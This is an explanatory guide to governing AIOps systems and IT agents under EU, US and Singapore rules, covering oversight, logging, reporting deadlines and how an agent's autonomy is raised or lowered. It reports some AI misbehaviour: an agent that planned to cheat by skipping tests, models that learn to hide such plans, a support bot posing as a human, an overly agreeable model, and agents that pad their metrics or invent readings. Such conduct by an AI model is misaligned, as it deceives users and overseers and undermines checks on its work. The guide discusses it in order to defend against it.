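A system is a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical damage or people from physical harm. Software that only informs staff, makes a service more efficient or provides cybersecurity doesn't qualify. The table applies the draft to a designated data-centre operator. The first, fourth and fifth rows follow the Commission's examples, and the others are inferences.

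| AI system | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Controls the fire alarms | Yes | It directly protects people and the building |
| Shuts servers down when the cooling fails | Probably | It prevents physical damage from overheating |
| Predicts when cooling pumps will wear out | Depends | Other safeguards may prevent the damage if it fails |
| Manages trouble tickets or predicts network load | No | It only improves the service |
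| Detects unauthorised logins | No | It serves only cybersecurity |
| Rolls back a faulty software release | Usually not | It restores a service but doesn't protect anything physical |

The pump example is hard to classify under the draft. The draft lists the detection of worn parts among safety functions, but it excludes a predictive maintenance tool for roads because that tool is only one of several precautions. The operator should therefore check whether an independent device, such as a simple temperature switch, would shut down the servers if the AI system missed a failing pump.

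The last row is open to dispute. Suppose a cloud provider hosts an ambulance dispatch service, and the provider's AIOps system suppresses the alerts that would have revealed an outage. Ambulances arrive late, although no equipment is damaged. Under the draft, a system that affects only a service's availability isn't a safety component. But the Omnibus added Article 6(1b), which makes an AI system a safety component if its failure "would endanger health and safety", even if its purpose is automation or efficiency.

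A regulation overrides guidelines, and the draft guidelines predate the new article. The final guidelines may still keep the draft's narrow reading of "safety component", because the Commission chose that reading even though the AI Act's original definition also covered dangerous failures. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Until then, a designated operator that hosts emergency or hospital services should record why it considers its AIOps system to be outside the high-risk class.

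A system stays in that class even if a person approves each action, because the Commission's draft classifies systems by their intended purpose. Systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks can be exempt, but the provider must document its reasons and register the system. The draft also classifies agents that split the work as a single system, such as when one reads temperatures, another diagnoses the fault and a third shuts down the servers.

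A customer can also turn an ordinary product into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. An IT department that connects a general-purpose agent to the cooling controls does this and takes on the provider's duties under Article 25. The European Union now requires the original provider to give the department information and technical access, unless the provider has clearly prohibited customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. A department should check for such a clause before it gives an agent control of physical equipment.

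### Two less obvious ways to become high-risk

Annex III also covers AI systems that allocate work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. Sending an incident to the payments team doesn't involve either. But a triage system that sends the hardest incidents to whichever engineer has recently been fastest may be allocating work based on individual behaviour. If managers also use its records to rank engineers, the case for classing it as high-risk is stronger. A department can avoid this by routing incidents to teams and using each team's rota to assign an engineer.

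The second case concerns virtual agents that answer the phone. The Commission's draft lists as high-risk a call-centre system that infers anger from a customer's voice and uses it to decide when to transfer the call to a person. The rules are stricter for an internal service desk. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in the workplace from biometric data, such as voice recordings, except for medical or safety reasons. A voice agent that detects frustration in employees' voices would probably be illegal, even if its only purpose was a faster hand-off. A trigger based on the words a user types doesn't use biometric data, so neither rule applies to it.

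### Logs, oversight and deployers' duties

Article 12 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in automatic logging of events throughout the system's life. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and monitor how the system works. For the system that shuts down servers, useful entries would include the temperature readings it received, the command it sent and any attempt by staff to stop it.

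Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The overseer must also remain aware of automation bias.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's main duties. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives.

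These articles set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. In Anthropic's test, paid testers refused fewer than 14% of the dangerous commands. A company could give similar reviewers training, written authority and a stop button and still have weak oversight. But Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a company that knows its reviewers approve nearly every planted error would struggle to defend its oversight.

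The start date is later for some systems than the table shows. If a provider lawfully puts the first unit of a high-risk system into service before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical units after that date without meeting the new requirements. For example, a data centre could install a cooling controller in 2029 that has not changed since it first went on sale in 2027. The exemption ends if the design changes significantly. It is less clear whether replacing the language model inside an agent, which many vendors do several times a year, counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

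Article 4 places a lighter duty on all deployers, including those with no high-risk systems. It used to require them to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. The Omnibus changed this to a duty to take measures that support staff learning, and the new text explicitly doesn't require deployers to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. An hour of general training might satisfy Article 4, but it wouldn't teach an on-call engineer to recognise a bad rollback.

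### Telling users that they are dealing with AI

The disclosure rule affects far more IT departments. Article 50(1) requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. No notice is needed if the use of AI is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

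The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) confirms that the duty applies from 2 August 2026. The duty comes from the AI Act and does not depend on the Commission's guidelines. The Commission approved the text of the guidelines on 20 July, but they were to apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. By 5 November, the web page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* offered versions in languages including Slovak and Swedish, so the translations were ready or nearly ready.

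According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the guidelines cover chatbots, voice assistants and AI agents, but not rule-based quick answers. A menu that always returns the same printer instructions therefore needs no notice. A department may still want to add one, because users can't easily tell when the replies switch from a fixed menu to a language model.

Cursor's support bot did what the rule is meant to prevent. It answered emails as "Sam", and a short email under a human name doesn't make the use of AI obvious. A label such as "AI assistant" in every message would solve the problem. An AIOps system that posts its diagnosis in an incident channel should also carry a label, since engineers may otherwise mistake the post for a colleague's opinion. The law is less clear in this case because the system may be posting a report rather than conversing with anyone.

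Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable format, according to the European Commission's summary of Article 50. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to do this. The extra time doesn't apply to the requirement to tell users that they are dealing with AI.

Disclosure doesn't make an answer correct, as the labelled but wrong advice at Meta showed, and it doesn't reduce a company's responsibility for that answer.

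### Resilience rules with or without AI

If an AIOps system helps run a bank's payment service, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) applies to the work it does. DORA makes the bank's management body, usually its board, ultimately responsible for managing IT risk, and the board must approve and oversee the arrangements for doing so. Under Article 28, the bank remains fully responsible for complying with the law when it uses outside IT services, including AIOps software bought from a vendor.

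Article 10 of DORA requires banks to have mechanisms that promptly detect unusual activity, including network performance problems. They must set alert thresholds, alert the relevant staff automatically and test these mechanisms regularly. A more detailed regulation, 2024/1774, requires them to prioritise alerts so that staff can handle incidents within the expected time, during and outside working hours. A suppression rule or triage model is part of these arrangements. A bank that can't explain why its filter withheld a payment alert has a problem under DORA, even though the AI Act doesn't class the filter as high-risk.

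The same regulation requires the people who approve a change, including a repair, to be independent of those who request and carry it out. It also requires the bank to have a procedure for abandoning or reversing a failed change. An agent that proposes and performs a rollback therefore can't also approve it. Approval by the engineer who assigned the task is questionable too, since she in effect requested the change. For small repairs that an agent makes alone, a bank could have an independent team approve the type of change and its limits in advance. DORA doesn't expressly forbid this, but the bank would have to show that the team had properly reviewed what it approved.

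NIS2 covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It is a directive, so organisations follow the national laws that implement it, and details vary. Management bodies must approve and oversee the cybersecurity measures and take training. National law must allow them to be held liable for failures. The measures must include incident handling, backups and supply chain security. Financial firms covered by DORA follow its rules on risk management and incident reporting instead of those in NIS2.

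Neither law requires a person to approve each action an AI system takes. A board could lawfully let an agent restart servers without human approval, provided the board manages the risk and can detect and reverse failures.

### How a downgraded alert delays a report

Both laws require organisations to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the reporting deadlines run from different moments. Suppose a bank's payment service fails for 15% of its customers at 09:00 on a Monday. An alert fires at 09:05, but the AIOps system wrongly rates it low severity and queues it. An engineer opens the alert at 15:00 and sees that payments are failing. At 16:00, the incident manager classifies the incident as major.

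Under DORA's classification rules, an incident that affects a critical service is major if it crosses at least two of several thresholds. Some break-ins count as major without this. This failure crossed one threshold at once by affecting more than 10% of the customers who use the service. It crossed another just after 11:00, when downtime for a critical function passed two hours. Downtime runs from when customers lose the service, not from when staff notice. The incident therefore became reportable almost four hours before anyone opened the alert.

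The bank must send its first notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no more than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The four-hour limit ends first, at 20:00 on Monday. With a correct severity rating, an engineer could have responded at 09:10 and the bank could have classified the incident soon after 11:00, which would have made the notification due soon after 15:00. The wrong rating delayed the deadline by about five hours, and customers probably waited longer for the repair too.

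A similar failure at a cloud provider would come under NIS2. Under an EU regulation, a cloud service outage is a significant incident if the service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes, so a complete outage that starts at 09:00 becomes significant at 09:30. The reporting clock starts only when the provider is aware of the significant incident, which the regulation explains as being reasonably certain of it after a first assessment. In the table, the engineer at the cloud provider also opens the alert at 15:00 and is reasonably certain by 15:30.

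| Report | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Deadline in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, first notification | Classification as major | 4 hours | Monday 20:00 |
| DORA, outer limit for the first notification | Awareness of the incident | 24 hours | Tuesday 15:00 |
| DORA, intermediate report | Sending the first notification | 72 hours | Thursday 20:00, if the bank notified at 20:00 on Monday |
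| DORA, final report | Sending the latest intermediate report | One month | A month after that report |
| NIS2, early warning | Awareness of the significant incident | 24 hours | Tuesday 15:30 |
| NIS2, incident notification | Awareness of the significant incident | 72 hours | Thursday 15:30 |
| NIS2, final report | Sending the incident notification | One month | A month after that notification |

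The table assumes that the bank became aware when the engineer read the alert. DORA doesn't define awareness, so a supervisor could argue that the bank became aware at 09:05, when its monitoring software recorded the failure. On Monday, the difference has no effect because the four-hour limit ends first. But if nobody had opened the alert until 10:00 on Tuesday, the 24-hour limit would already have passed if counted from 09:05 on Monday.

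A bank that classifies an incident as major after the first 24 hours must still notify the authority within four hours of classifying it. Meeting that deadline doesn't excuse the delay, because the bank also has a duty to detect incidents promptly. The authority can ask, for example, why the bank took a day to notice that 15% of its customers couldn't pay.

The bank shouldn't rely on the AIOps system's severity rating to decide whether to start this process. A simple program with no language model could count failed payments and minutes of downtime, and call the incident manager after, say, 60 minutes if more than 8% of customers are affected. It would have called her at 10:00, an hour before the incident crossed the second threshold.

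Under the classification rules, smaller incidents also count as one major, reportable incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria. Banks must check for this every month. If a release causes two failures and an agent wrongly attributes the second to the network, the bank may never connect them.

If a virtual agent gives strangers access to employees' or customers' accounts, the General Data Protection Regulation normally requires the organisation to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. There is an exception for breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights at risk, but it will rarely cover a password reset sent to the wrong person.

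### The United States and Singapore

The United States has no general federal law that requires logs or human oversight for AIOps systems the way the AI Act does for high-risk systems. Such duties come mostly from industry-specific rules and state laws. Since 2022, banks have had to notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious computer-security incident has occurred. The rule covers outages with no attacker, so it could apply to the payment failure. If the bank made that determination at 16:00 on Monday, it would have until 04:00 on Wednesday.

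Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and they must not delay that decision unreasonably. An ordinary software fault usually falls outside this rule because it isn't a security incident. A 2022 law on critical infrastructure requires companies to report within 72 hours, but only once the government's final rule is in effect.

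State laws on disclosing bots tend to be narrower than Article 50. California's 2019 law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote, so it doesn't cover a virtual agent that only resets employees' passwords.

Singapore has no general AI law either, but its rules for banks set tighter time limits than DORA. The Monetary Authority of Singapore requires banks to report a serious IT incident within an hour of discovering it and to send an analysis of the root cause within 14 days. If the hour ran from the engineer's discovery at 15:00, the bank would have to report by 16:00. Each critical system may also have no more than four hours of unscheduled downtime in any 12 months. The outage in the example lasted at least six hours, so the bank would have broken this limit before anyone read the alert.

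If the reporting deadline runs from classification, staff have time to understand an incident, but an organisation that is slow to classify it also gets longer to report. A deadline of one hour from discovery leaves almost no time for diagnosis, so the bank has to be ready to send an incomplete report. An AIOps system could draft this report from the monitoring data, as long as a person checks it and the draft separates facts from guesses.

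### What the voluntary standards ask for

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and independent auditors can certify compliance. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, has no certification. *Govern*, part of the framework's accompanying playbook, suggests specific actions. Version 5 of ITIL, the service-management guidance, succeeded ITIL 4 in 2026. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets research priorities for AI safety, and a companion report covers managing AI agents.

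| Document | What it asks for | What it leaves to the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Defined roles, risk and impact assessments, monitoring, event logs and regular internal audits | Which controls apply, and how much error is acceptable |
| NIST framework and playbook | Named people for monitoring and incident response, ways to contest AI decisions, and a list of AI systems | Its tolerance for risk and how often to review each system |
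| ITIL | Managed incidents and changes, with someone authorised to approve each type of change | Which changes an agent may make alone |
| Singapore Consensus, companion report | Ten principles for agents, including least privilege, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight | Most of the choices about how to apply them |

None of the four sets a minimum for the errors a reviewer must catch or a maximum for the approvals one person can handle in a shift. This is reasonable, because limits suitable for restarting a test server would be far too lax for a payment database. But two companies can therefore follow the same standard with very different results. One may test its reviewers with planted errors every month, while the other records only that a reviewer exists.

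An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company has an AI management system, not that its agent diagnoses incidents correctly. A buyer should ask which AI systems the certificate covers, since the product on sale may not be one of them. The buyer should also ask for the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company uses and justifies those it leaves out. The certificate doesn't prove compliance with the EU AI Act either. The Act gives a legal presumption of conformity only to systems that follow harmonised European standards, and delays in preparing those standards were one reason the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

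NIST recommends a process, borrowed from ordinary IT management, for "appeal and override", in which a person can review and change an AI system's decision. A virtual agent could have a button that sends a refused request to staff. An AIOps system could let an engineer restore a suppressed alert and stop the filter from hiding it again. NIST also suggests keeping an inventory of all AI systems, or at least the high-risk ones. An IT department should include the small models inside its monitoring tools, which are easy to overlook because they were not bought as AI. NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards, so contracts should name the version they cite.

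In ITIL 4, a standard change is a low-risk, well-understood change that an organisation authorises in advance, such as restarting one of 40 identical servers. This category is useful for autonomous repairs because a department can give an agent its existing list of standard changes instead of inventing a new approval system. However, people may have judged those changes safe because they assumed an engineer would notice anything odd while making them, so each one needs another review before an agent takes over. PeopleCert's ITIL certificates for individuals show that staff know the guidance, but they don't cover the software staff use.

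The ten principles in the Singapore Consensus's companion report come closest to the controls an AI agent needs. They include narrow permissions (least privilege), a separate identity for each agent and a way to stop it partway through a task (interruptibility). Bengio and colleagues caution that practices for some principles are much more mature than for others, and that those for systems of several agents are among the least settled. They also warn that AI developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, which can leave people unable to verify the oversight. An IT department has the same problem if one model proposes repairs, a second approves them and no person checks the second model's decisions.

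More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Consensus, including researchers, AI developers and government institutes. It has no legal force, and Bengio and colleagues describe it as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". They also find that responsibility for managing agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects. This fairly describes how companies build agents, but it could leave an IT department with no one to turn to when a repair goes wrong. DORA is clearer, since a bank remains responsible to its supervisor however many suppliers contributed to the agent.

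## Who is accountable, and what must be recorded and reviewed

Even where the law makes an organisation responsible for its AI agents, the organisation has to decide which of its people is accountable for them, and many haven't. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* cites a 2025 survey by the software company Asana, in which a third of 2,025 office workers had no idea whom to contact about a problem with AI. It also cites a Wharton report in which a third of companies had no single role accountable for AI. If an agent keeps restarting the payment service at night, somebody must have the authority to remove its restart tool by morning, and staff need to know who that is.

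### Decisions to reserve for people

Six kinds of decision in IT operations should stay with named people because they set the limits on the software or commit the organisation to something it can't undo. This applies even though software can collect the facts for almost any decision and may sometimes assess them better than a tired manager.

A person should set an agent's permissions. An agent that can widen its own permissions has no dependable limits, since a single mistake could remove the rules meant to contain it. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes giving agents more freedom on repeated tasks, but has a person authorise every increase in autonomy. A person should also control the policy for suppressing alerts. An agent may propose silencing a nightly alert, but if it also had the final say, its mistake would hide the evidence that staff need to discover the mistake.

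People should also decide which risks to accept. A model might estimate that unattended restarts will cause one short outage a year. The company has to weigh the harm to customers against what it gains, and justify its decision to those customers. NIST suggests that senior managers declare how much risk the organisation will tolerate and delegate authority to each level below them. The head of payments could then accept the risk of a failed restart, while an executive would decide whether to accept the risk of losing payments.

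Declaring a major incident takes engineers off other work and may lead to a public statement. But a late declaration usually does more harm than a false one, so software should be able to start the process but not end it. For example, it could call the incident manager and open a provisional major incident if she doesn't answer within ten minutes. Only a person could then lower the severity.

A report to a regulator is a formal statement by the organisation. Whoever sends it has to judge which facts are firm enough to include, and the regulator may phone them with questions an hour later. AI can help draft the report, but it shouldn't be allowed to decide that an incident doesn't need one, because people might never check that decision.

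A change that cannot be rolled back should require approval from the person who would answer for any loss. Emergencies that develop in seconds are an exception. If a data centre's cooling fails, waiting for approval could destroy the servers, but shutting them down at once may lose unsaved data. The responsible manager can decide in advance at what temperature the system shuts servers down and which ones it must leave running.

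A person must also review users' disputes. Suppose a thief steals an employee's phone, and the virtual agent refuses to unlock her account because she can't confirm her identity without it. The refusal follows the rules, so asking again will produce the same answer. A staff member can verify her identity another way, and may also notice that the rule fails everyone who loses a phone.

Security analysts seem to make most judgements themselves even without such rules. In a ten-month trial described by ITPro, 45 analysts at the security company eSentire asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, but they asked for a recommendation in only 4% of them. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and analysts may ask a better one for recommendations more often.

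### Who does what

The six decisions need people with enough authority to carry them out. A department could divide the work like this:

| Role | Answers for | Must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable owner | The AI system's permissions, results and continued use | Remove a tool or switch the system off the same day |
| Approver | Each risky change that she authorises | Refuse without having to justify it |
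| On-call engineer | Restoring the service, with or without the agent | Stop the agent and work by hand |
| Service-desk lead | Hand-offs, wrong answers and users' disputes | Overrule the virtual agent |
| Knowledge owner | The accuracy of an article or runbook | Withdraw it at once |
| Supplier | Faults in its product and notice of changes | Provide logs and technical help during an incident |

In a small department, one person may have several of these roles, but the approver cannot be the person who requested the change. NIST also advises separating the managers who develop AI systems from those who test them, since a team that has spent a year on an agent will want it to pass.

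Each agent should have one person as its owner, with a deputy, because a committee may be too slow to switch it off in an emergency at night. If an agent works on several services, the head of each service should decide what it may do there, but the owner is still accountable for the agent itself. The supplier can't accept risk on the customer's behalf.

### When a named person only absorbs the blame

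Naming an owner can make matters worse. If the owner can't change the agent's permissions, and the approver can't see what she is approving, naming them doesn't improve safety and gives the company someone to blame. In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that takes the impact of a crash. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier disasters, finds this pattern in the crash of an Uber self-driving car and in accounts of Chernobyl that blame the plant's operators. It argues that putting a human in the loop can shift liability from an AI system's provider to its users.

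*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how people feel in that position. In it, 274 people monitored a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Each emergency had six possible responses, and an AI system left six, four, two or one of them available. The last emergency ended in a crash whatever the person chose. People with one available response felt less responsible for the crash than the others, while people with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Everyone could also reject all the responses, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because doing nothing couldn't save the drone.

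The participants weren't professional overseers, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. But an on-call engineer is in much the same position if her only options are to approve the agent's rollback or leave customers unable to pay. Because she could in theory refuse, the company's records will show that she made a choice.

Faas and colleagues cite two conditions that philosophers usually set for moral responsibility. The person must have understood the situation well enough, and her actions must have contributed to the outcome. When an approval goes wrong, a department can ask whether the engineer could have discovered the danger with the evidence and time she had, and whether her refusal would have prevented the harm. If either answer is no, the review should concentrate on whoever designed the approval step.

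*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) would place responsibility entirely on the people who configure an agent. It also recommends strict liability, under which a company is liable even if nobody proves it was careless. This would stop companies from escaping responsibility by blaming an agent's apparent judgement, but "entirely" goes too far. An engineer who ignores a clear warning is also at fault, as is a supplier that changes a model without telling its customers.

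The objection is therefore a good argument against naming people who have no power. Anyone named as an owner needs money for repairs and access to the off switch. One sign of trouble is an owner who has received a dozen requests for more authority and never refused or reduced one.

### The control record

A control record states what an AI system is for, what it may do and who is accountable for it. It includes most terms of the assurance contract that Bilal and colleagues propose, along with known failures, a fallback and a review date. Each function should have its own record, because rules shared by restarts and database failovers will be too strict for restarts or too loose for failovers.

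The department should write the record before the system goes live. Singapore takes a similar approach in its guidance for organisations that deploy agents, announced in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Under the guidance, organisations should choose suitable uses and limit an agent's access to tools at the design stage, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*.

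These two records cover the automatic restarts and the locked account from earlier examples. A real record would list a name and phone number beside each job title.

| Field | Automatic restarts | Account unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Revive a payment instance that has stopped responding | Let an employee back in after she mistypes her password |
| Data | Health checks, memory readings, release log | Lock status, recent failed logins, identity check |
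| Tools | Read monitoring data, save a copy of memory, restart one instance | Read lock status, send a confirmation request, unlock |
| Permissions | The 40 payment instances; no deletions or release changes | The account whose owner has just passed the check; no resets or administrators' accounts |
| Authority level | L4 (pre-approved action) | L4 (pre-approved action) |
| Approval rules | Pre-approved for one instance at a time, three an hour, while the others are healthy; otherwise the on-call engineer | Pre-approved after the identity check; otherwise service-desk staff |
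| Known failures | Restarts can hide a faulty release; the saved memory may contain payment data | A password guesser gets more attempts; employees without their phones can't pass the check |
| Fallback | The on-call engineer restarts the instance by hand | A phone line to the service desk |
| Owner | Head of payments | Service-desk manager |
| Next review | 1 March 2027, or sooner after a major change | 1 March 2027, or sooner after a major change |

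Writing down a limit doesn't enforce it, as Bilal and colleagues point out about agent cards, a similar kind of document. ITSM.tools' *Why AI Agent Governance Belongs in ITSM*, by an employee of the software vendor ManageEngine, warns that organisations may know what an agent is supposed to reach but not what it can reach. A simple program should therefore compare the record with the live permissions every night. If the record lists 40 instances and the agent's account covers 400, the owner should hear about it the next morning.

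### What a log must hold

An auditor, or an engineer from another team, should be able to work out from the log why a system acted without asking anyone who was there. Alexander Feick of eSentire told ITPro that a trace should show who or what started an action, the evidence and tools it relied on, what it changed and which checks it passed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, also want investigators to have documentation of the system and its tools, because a list of actions doesn't explain why the agent chose them. For IT operations, the log should hold:

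- the trigger, the time (in one time zone) and the identities of the user, agent and approver
- the versions of the model, instructions, tools, runbooks and approval rules in force
- each query and article the system used, with a copy of the result and a note of any missing data
- the proposed action, the alternatives and the stated uncertainty
- each check at the approval gate, and its result
- what the approver saw, which evidence she opened and how long she took
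- each command and reply, with the state of the service before and after
- the test of the outcome, and any later reversal, hand-off or complaint.

Suppressed alerts and refused requests must be recorded too, even though they change nothing. For a suppressed alert, the record only needs to include the alert's content, the time, and the version of the rule or model that suppressed it.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give an agent's own account of its reasoning. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* dismisses such explanations as stories made up afterwards, and would accept only records that the surrounding infrastructure captured at the time. Ezell and colleagues want to keep the model's chain of thought, the text it produces while it works. They cite a test in which this text revealed an OpenAI agent's plan to cheat by skipping some of the tests on its code, and a finding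 that penalising a model for such thoughts during training can lead it to hide the behaviour. A sensible compromise is to keep the text but treat it as a lead. If it mentions rising memory use, the investigator should look for the query that measured memory. If there isn't one, the agent may have invented the reading.

The agent must not be able to edit its own log. Malik's design records every tool use in an immutable audit trail. The log also needs protection from curious staff, since it may contain employees' messages and customers' records.

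A department can test its logs with little effort by picking an action at random once a quarter and giving the log to an engineer from another team. If she can't explain within an hour what happened and who allowed it, the log is missing information. Running the agent again is no substitute for a complete log, because a language model may respond differently the second time.

### Reviews, stop tests and retirement

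Each function needs its own measure of success, and every measure leaves something out.

| Function | Main measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression and triage | Incidents that lost all their alerts | Incidents that never raised an alert |
| Diagnosis | Share of confirmed causes that the agent named first | Incidents that the agent didn't attempt |
| Repair | Services that recover and are still healthy a day later | Side effects on other services |
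| Virtual agent | Problems that users confirm as solved | Wrong answers that satisfied the user |
| Human approval | Share of planted errors that reviewers refuse | Less careful work when nobody expects a test |

An agent can improve most of these figures by attempting only easy cases, so Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting eligible cases as well as attempted ones. They also advise teams to monitor how often the agent abstains, how often people overrule it and how often its changes need a rollback.

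Reviewers need monitoring as well. *Making Agents More Consistent* proposes recording how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they reject requests and how often they open the evidence. If reviewers approve requests within seconds, never open the evidence and reject nothing for a quarter, the agent can't be given more unattended work in that area.

A yearly or half-yearly review can catch slow decline, but some changes should trigger one sooner. A new model may interpret an old runbook differently, and a new tool may give the agent powers that nobody considered at the last review. A new source of monitoring data can make one service look less healthy than the others because it now reports more. A revised runbook may contain a command that works on only half the servers. The supplier might change a setting, such as whether the agent asks for approval by default. ITSM.tools claims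 that most changes to agents happen without review, testing or documentation, but gives no figures.

Suppliers don't always foresee the effects of their own changes. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 OpenAI update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI said that several changes had looked beneficial separately but might have caused the problem together. A department should therefore rerun its saved test cases on the whole system after a change, not just on the part that changed. Its contract should require notice of new versions, and running a few test cases every night may reveal changes the supplier doesn't announce.

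The stop mechanism also needs regular tests, perhaps once a quarter and after any change to the agent's accounts. Someone on the night shift should press the stop button while the agent is halfway through a practice repair, and the team should measure the time from then until the last write action finishes. Disabling the agent's account may not stop it if it holds an access token that remains valid for an hour or has commands already queued. A sudden stop could leave two payment instances on the old release and 38 on the new one, so the on-call engineer needs a procedure for finishing or reversing the work by hand.

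*Making Agents More Consistent* describes a different stop test, in which researchers give an agent a simulated task, remove the task's purpose, and check whether the agent stops. For example, an agent should stop restarting an instance once engineers have taken it out of service.

When a department retires an agent, it has to delete the agent's accounts, keys and scheduled jobs, and end the supplier's access. Someone should try the old credentials to confirm they no longer work. Suppression rules the agent helped write will stay active unless somebody reviews them. NIST points out that other systems may depend on a retired one. It also notes that investigators may need the retired system's records later, so the department should keep the logs after it removes the access.

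### Raising and lowering authority

An agent's authority often grows through small changes that nobody treats as a decision. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) guards against this by defining promotion as any change that allows a consequential request the old rules would have blocked. Raising the limit from three restarts an hour to six is therefore a promotion, even though the agent stays at the same level.

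Zhao and colleagues list six questions that a review should answer before it raises an agent's authority. This is how a team might answer them for an agent that now needs approval for each restart and would no longer need it:

| Question | Answer for unattended restarts |
|---|---|
| Which components and periods does each claim rest on? | One instance's health checks and memory use over the last ten minutes |
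| Which tools can the agent call? | Monitoring, the memory copy and the restart |
| Which calls change something? | The restart, and the copy, which writes a file |
| How does the agent express doubt or decline to act? | It pages the engineer if the health checks disagree |
| What confirms recovery, and what triggers a rollback? | Ten minutes of good health; a restart has no rollback, so after a failure the instance goes out of service and the engineer gets a page |
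| What kind of test supports the new level? | Approved restarts on the live service |

The record of approved restarts has to be much longer than most people would expect. Suppose the team will tolerate one harmful restart in 100, and the agent's first 30 restarts all go well. After *n* restarts without harm, the highest rate of harm still consistent with the record, at 95% confidence, is

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

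| Restarts, none harmful | Highest plausible rate of harm | Chance of this record if 2% of restarts do harm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 82% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 13% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

An agent that causes harm twice as often as the team tolerates has a better than even chance of completing 30 restarts without causing any. If the team checks restarts in batches of 30 and promotes the agent after its first harm-free batch, the agent has a 96% chance of being promoted within four batches.

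The team needs 299 restarts without harm to show that the rate is below 1%, which would take about seven months at ten a week. The supplier may well replace the model before then. The calculation also assumes that the restarts are independent. If one fault caused 25 of the first 30 restarts in a single night, those 25 count for little more than one success.

Some actions are too rare for this method. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that even a perfect local record may never justify giving such actions more autonomy. A company that switches to its standby database six times a year would need 50 years to collect 299 examples, so a person should keep approving each switch.

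The team can accept weaker evidence when a failure does little harm. A bad restart briefly affects one of 40 instances, so the owner could reasonably accept a failure rate of 9.5% while the hourly limit is in force. The same 30 successes wouldn't justify unattended rollbacks of the entire payment service. Expired evidence can't support a promotion either, according to *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*.

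Approval rates are a poor basis for giving an agent more authority. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a practitioner who suggests doing so once people approve about 95% of the agent's proposals without changes, and notes that no measurement supports this number. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposals are wrong. With a careful reviewer who rejects 60% of the wrong proposals and none of the good ones, the agent has a 94% approval rate and falls short of the threshold. With a careless reviewer who rejects only 20% of the wrong ones, the same agent reaches 98% and qualifies. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in its own promotion rule, since few corrections can mean either a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking.

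The team should therefore judge the agent by what happened after each action. Malik requires good results for a minimum period on each of five measures: success rate, resolution time, unnecessary actions, rollbacks and human overrides. He doesn't give the thresholds, so other companies can't copy the rule, but an agent would be unlikely to meet it through approvals alone.

Reducing an agent's autonomy can be much faster than increasing it, because a mistaken reduction only means that engineers approve restarts again for a while. *Making Agents More Consistent* allows any person or automatic check to reduce autonomy without further authorisation.

 

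The team should demote the agent after one severe failure, such as restarting an instance that held the only copy of customers' data. For minor failures, it should wait for a set number so that the agent doesn't constantly switch between levels. Suppose the team demotes the agent after three failures in a batch of 50 restarts. An agent that fails 1% of the time would be demoted through bad luck in about 1.4% of batches, while one that fails 10% of the time would be demoted in 89%. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, also demotes an agent automatically when a model upgrade worsens the agent's test results.

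Demoting an agent works only if people can take back its work. A team that has halved its on-call rota because an agent handles restarts will hesitate to demote it, so the owner should keep enough trained engineers to carry out the fallback specified in the control record.

### Reviewing an incident that involved AI

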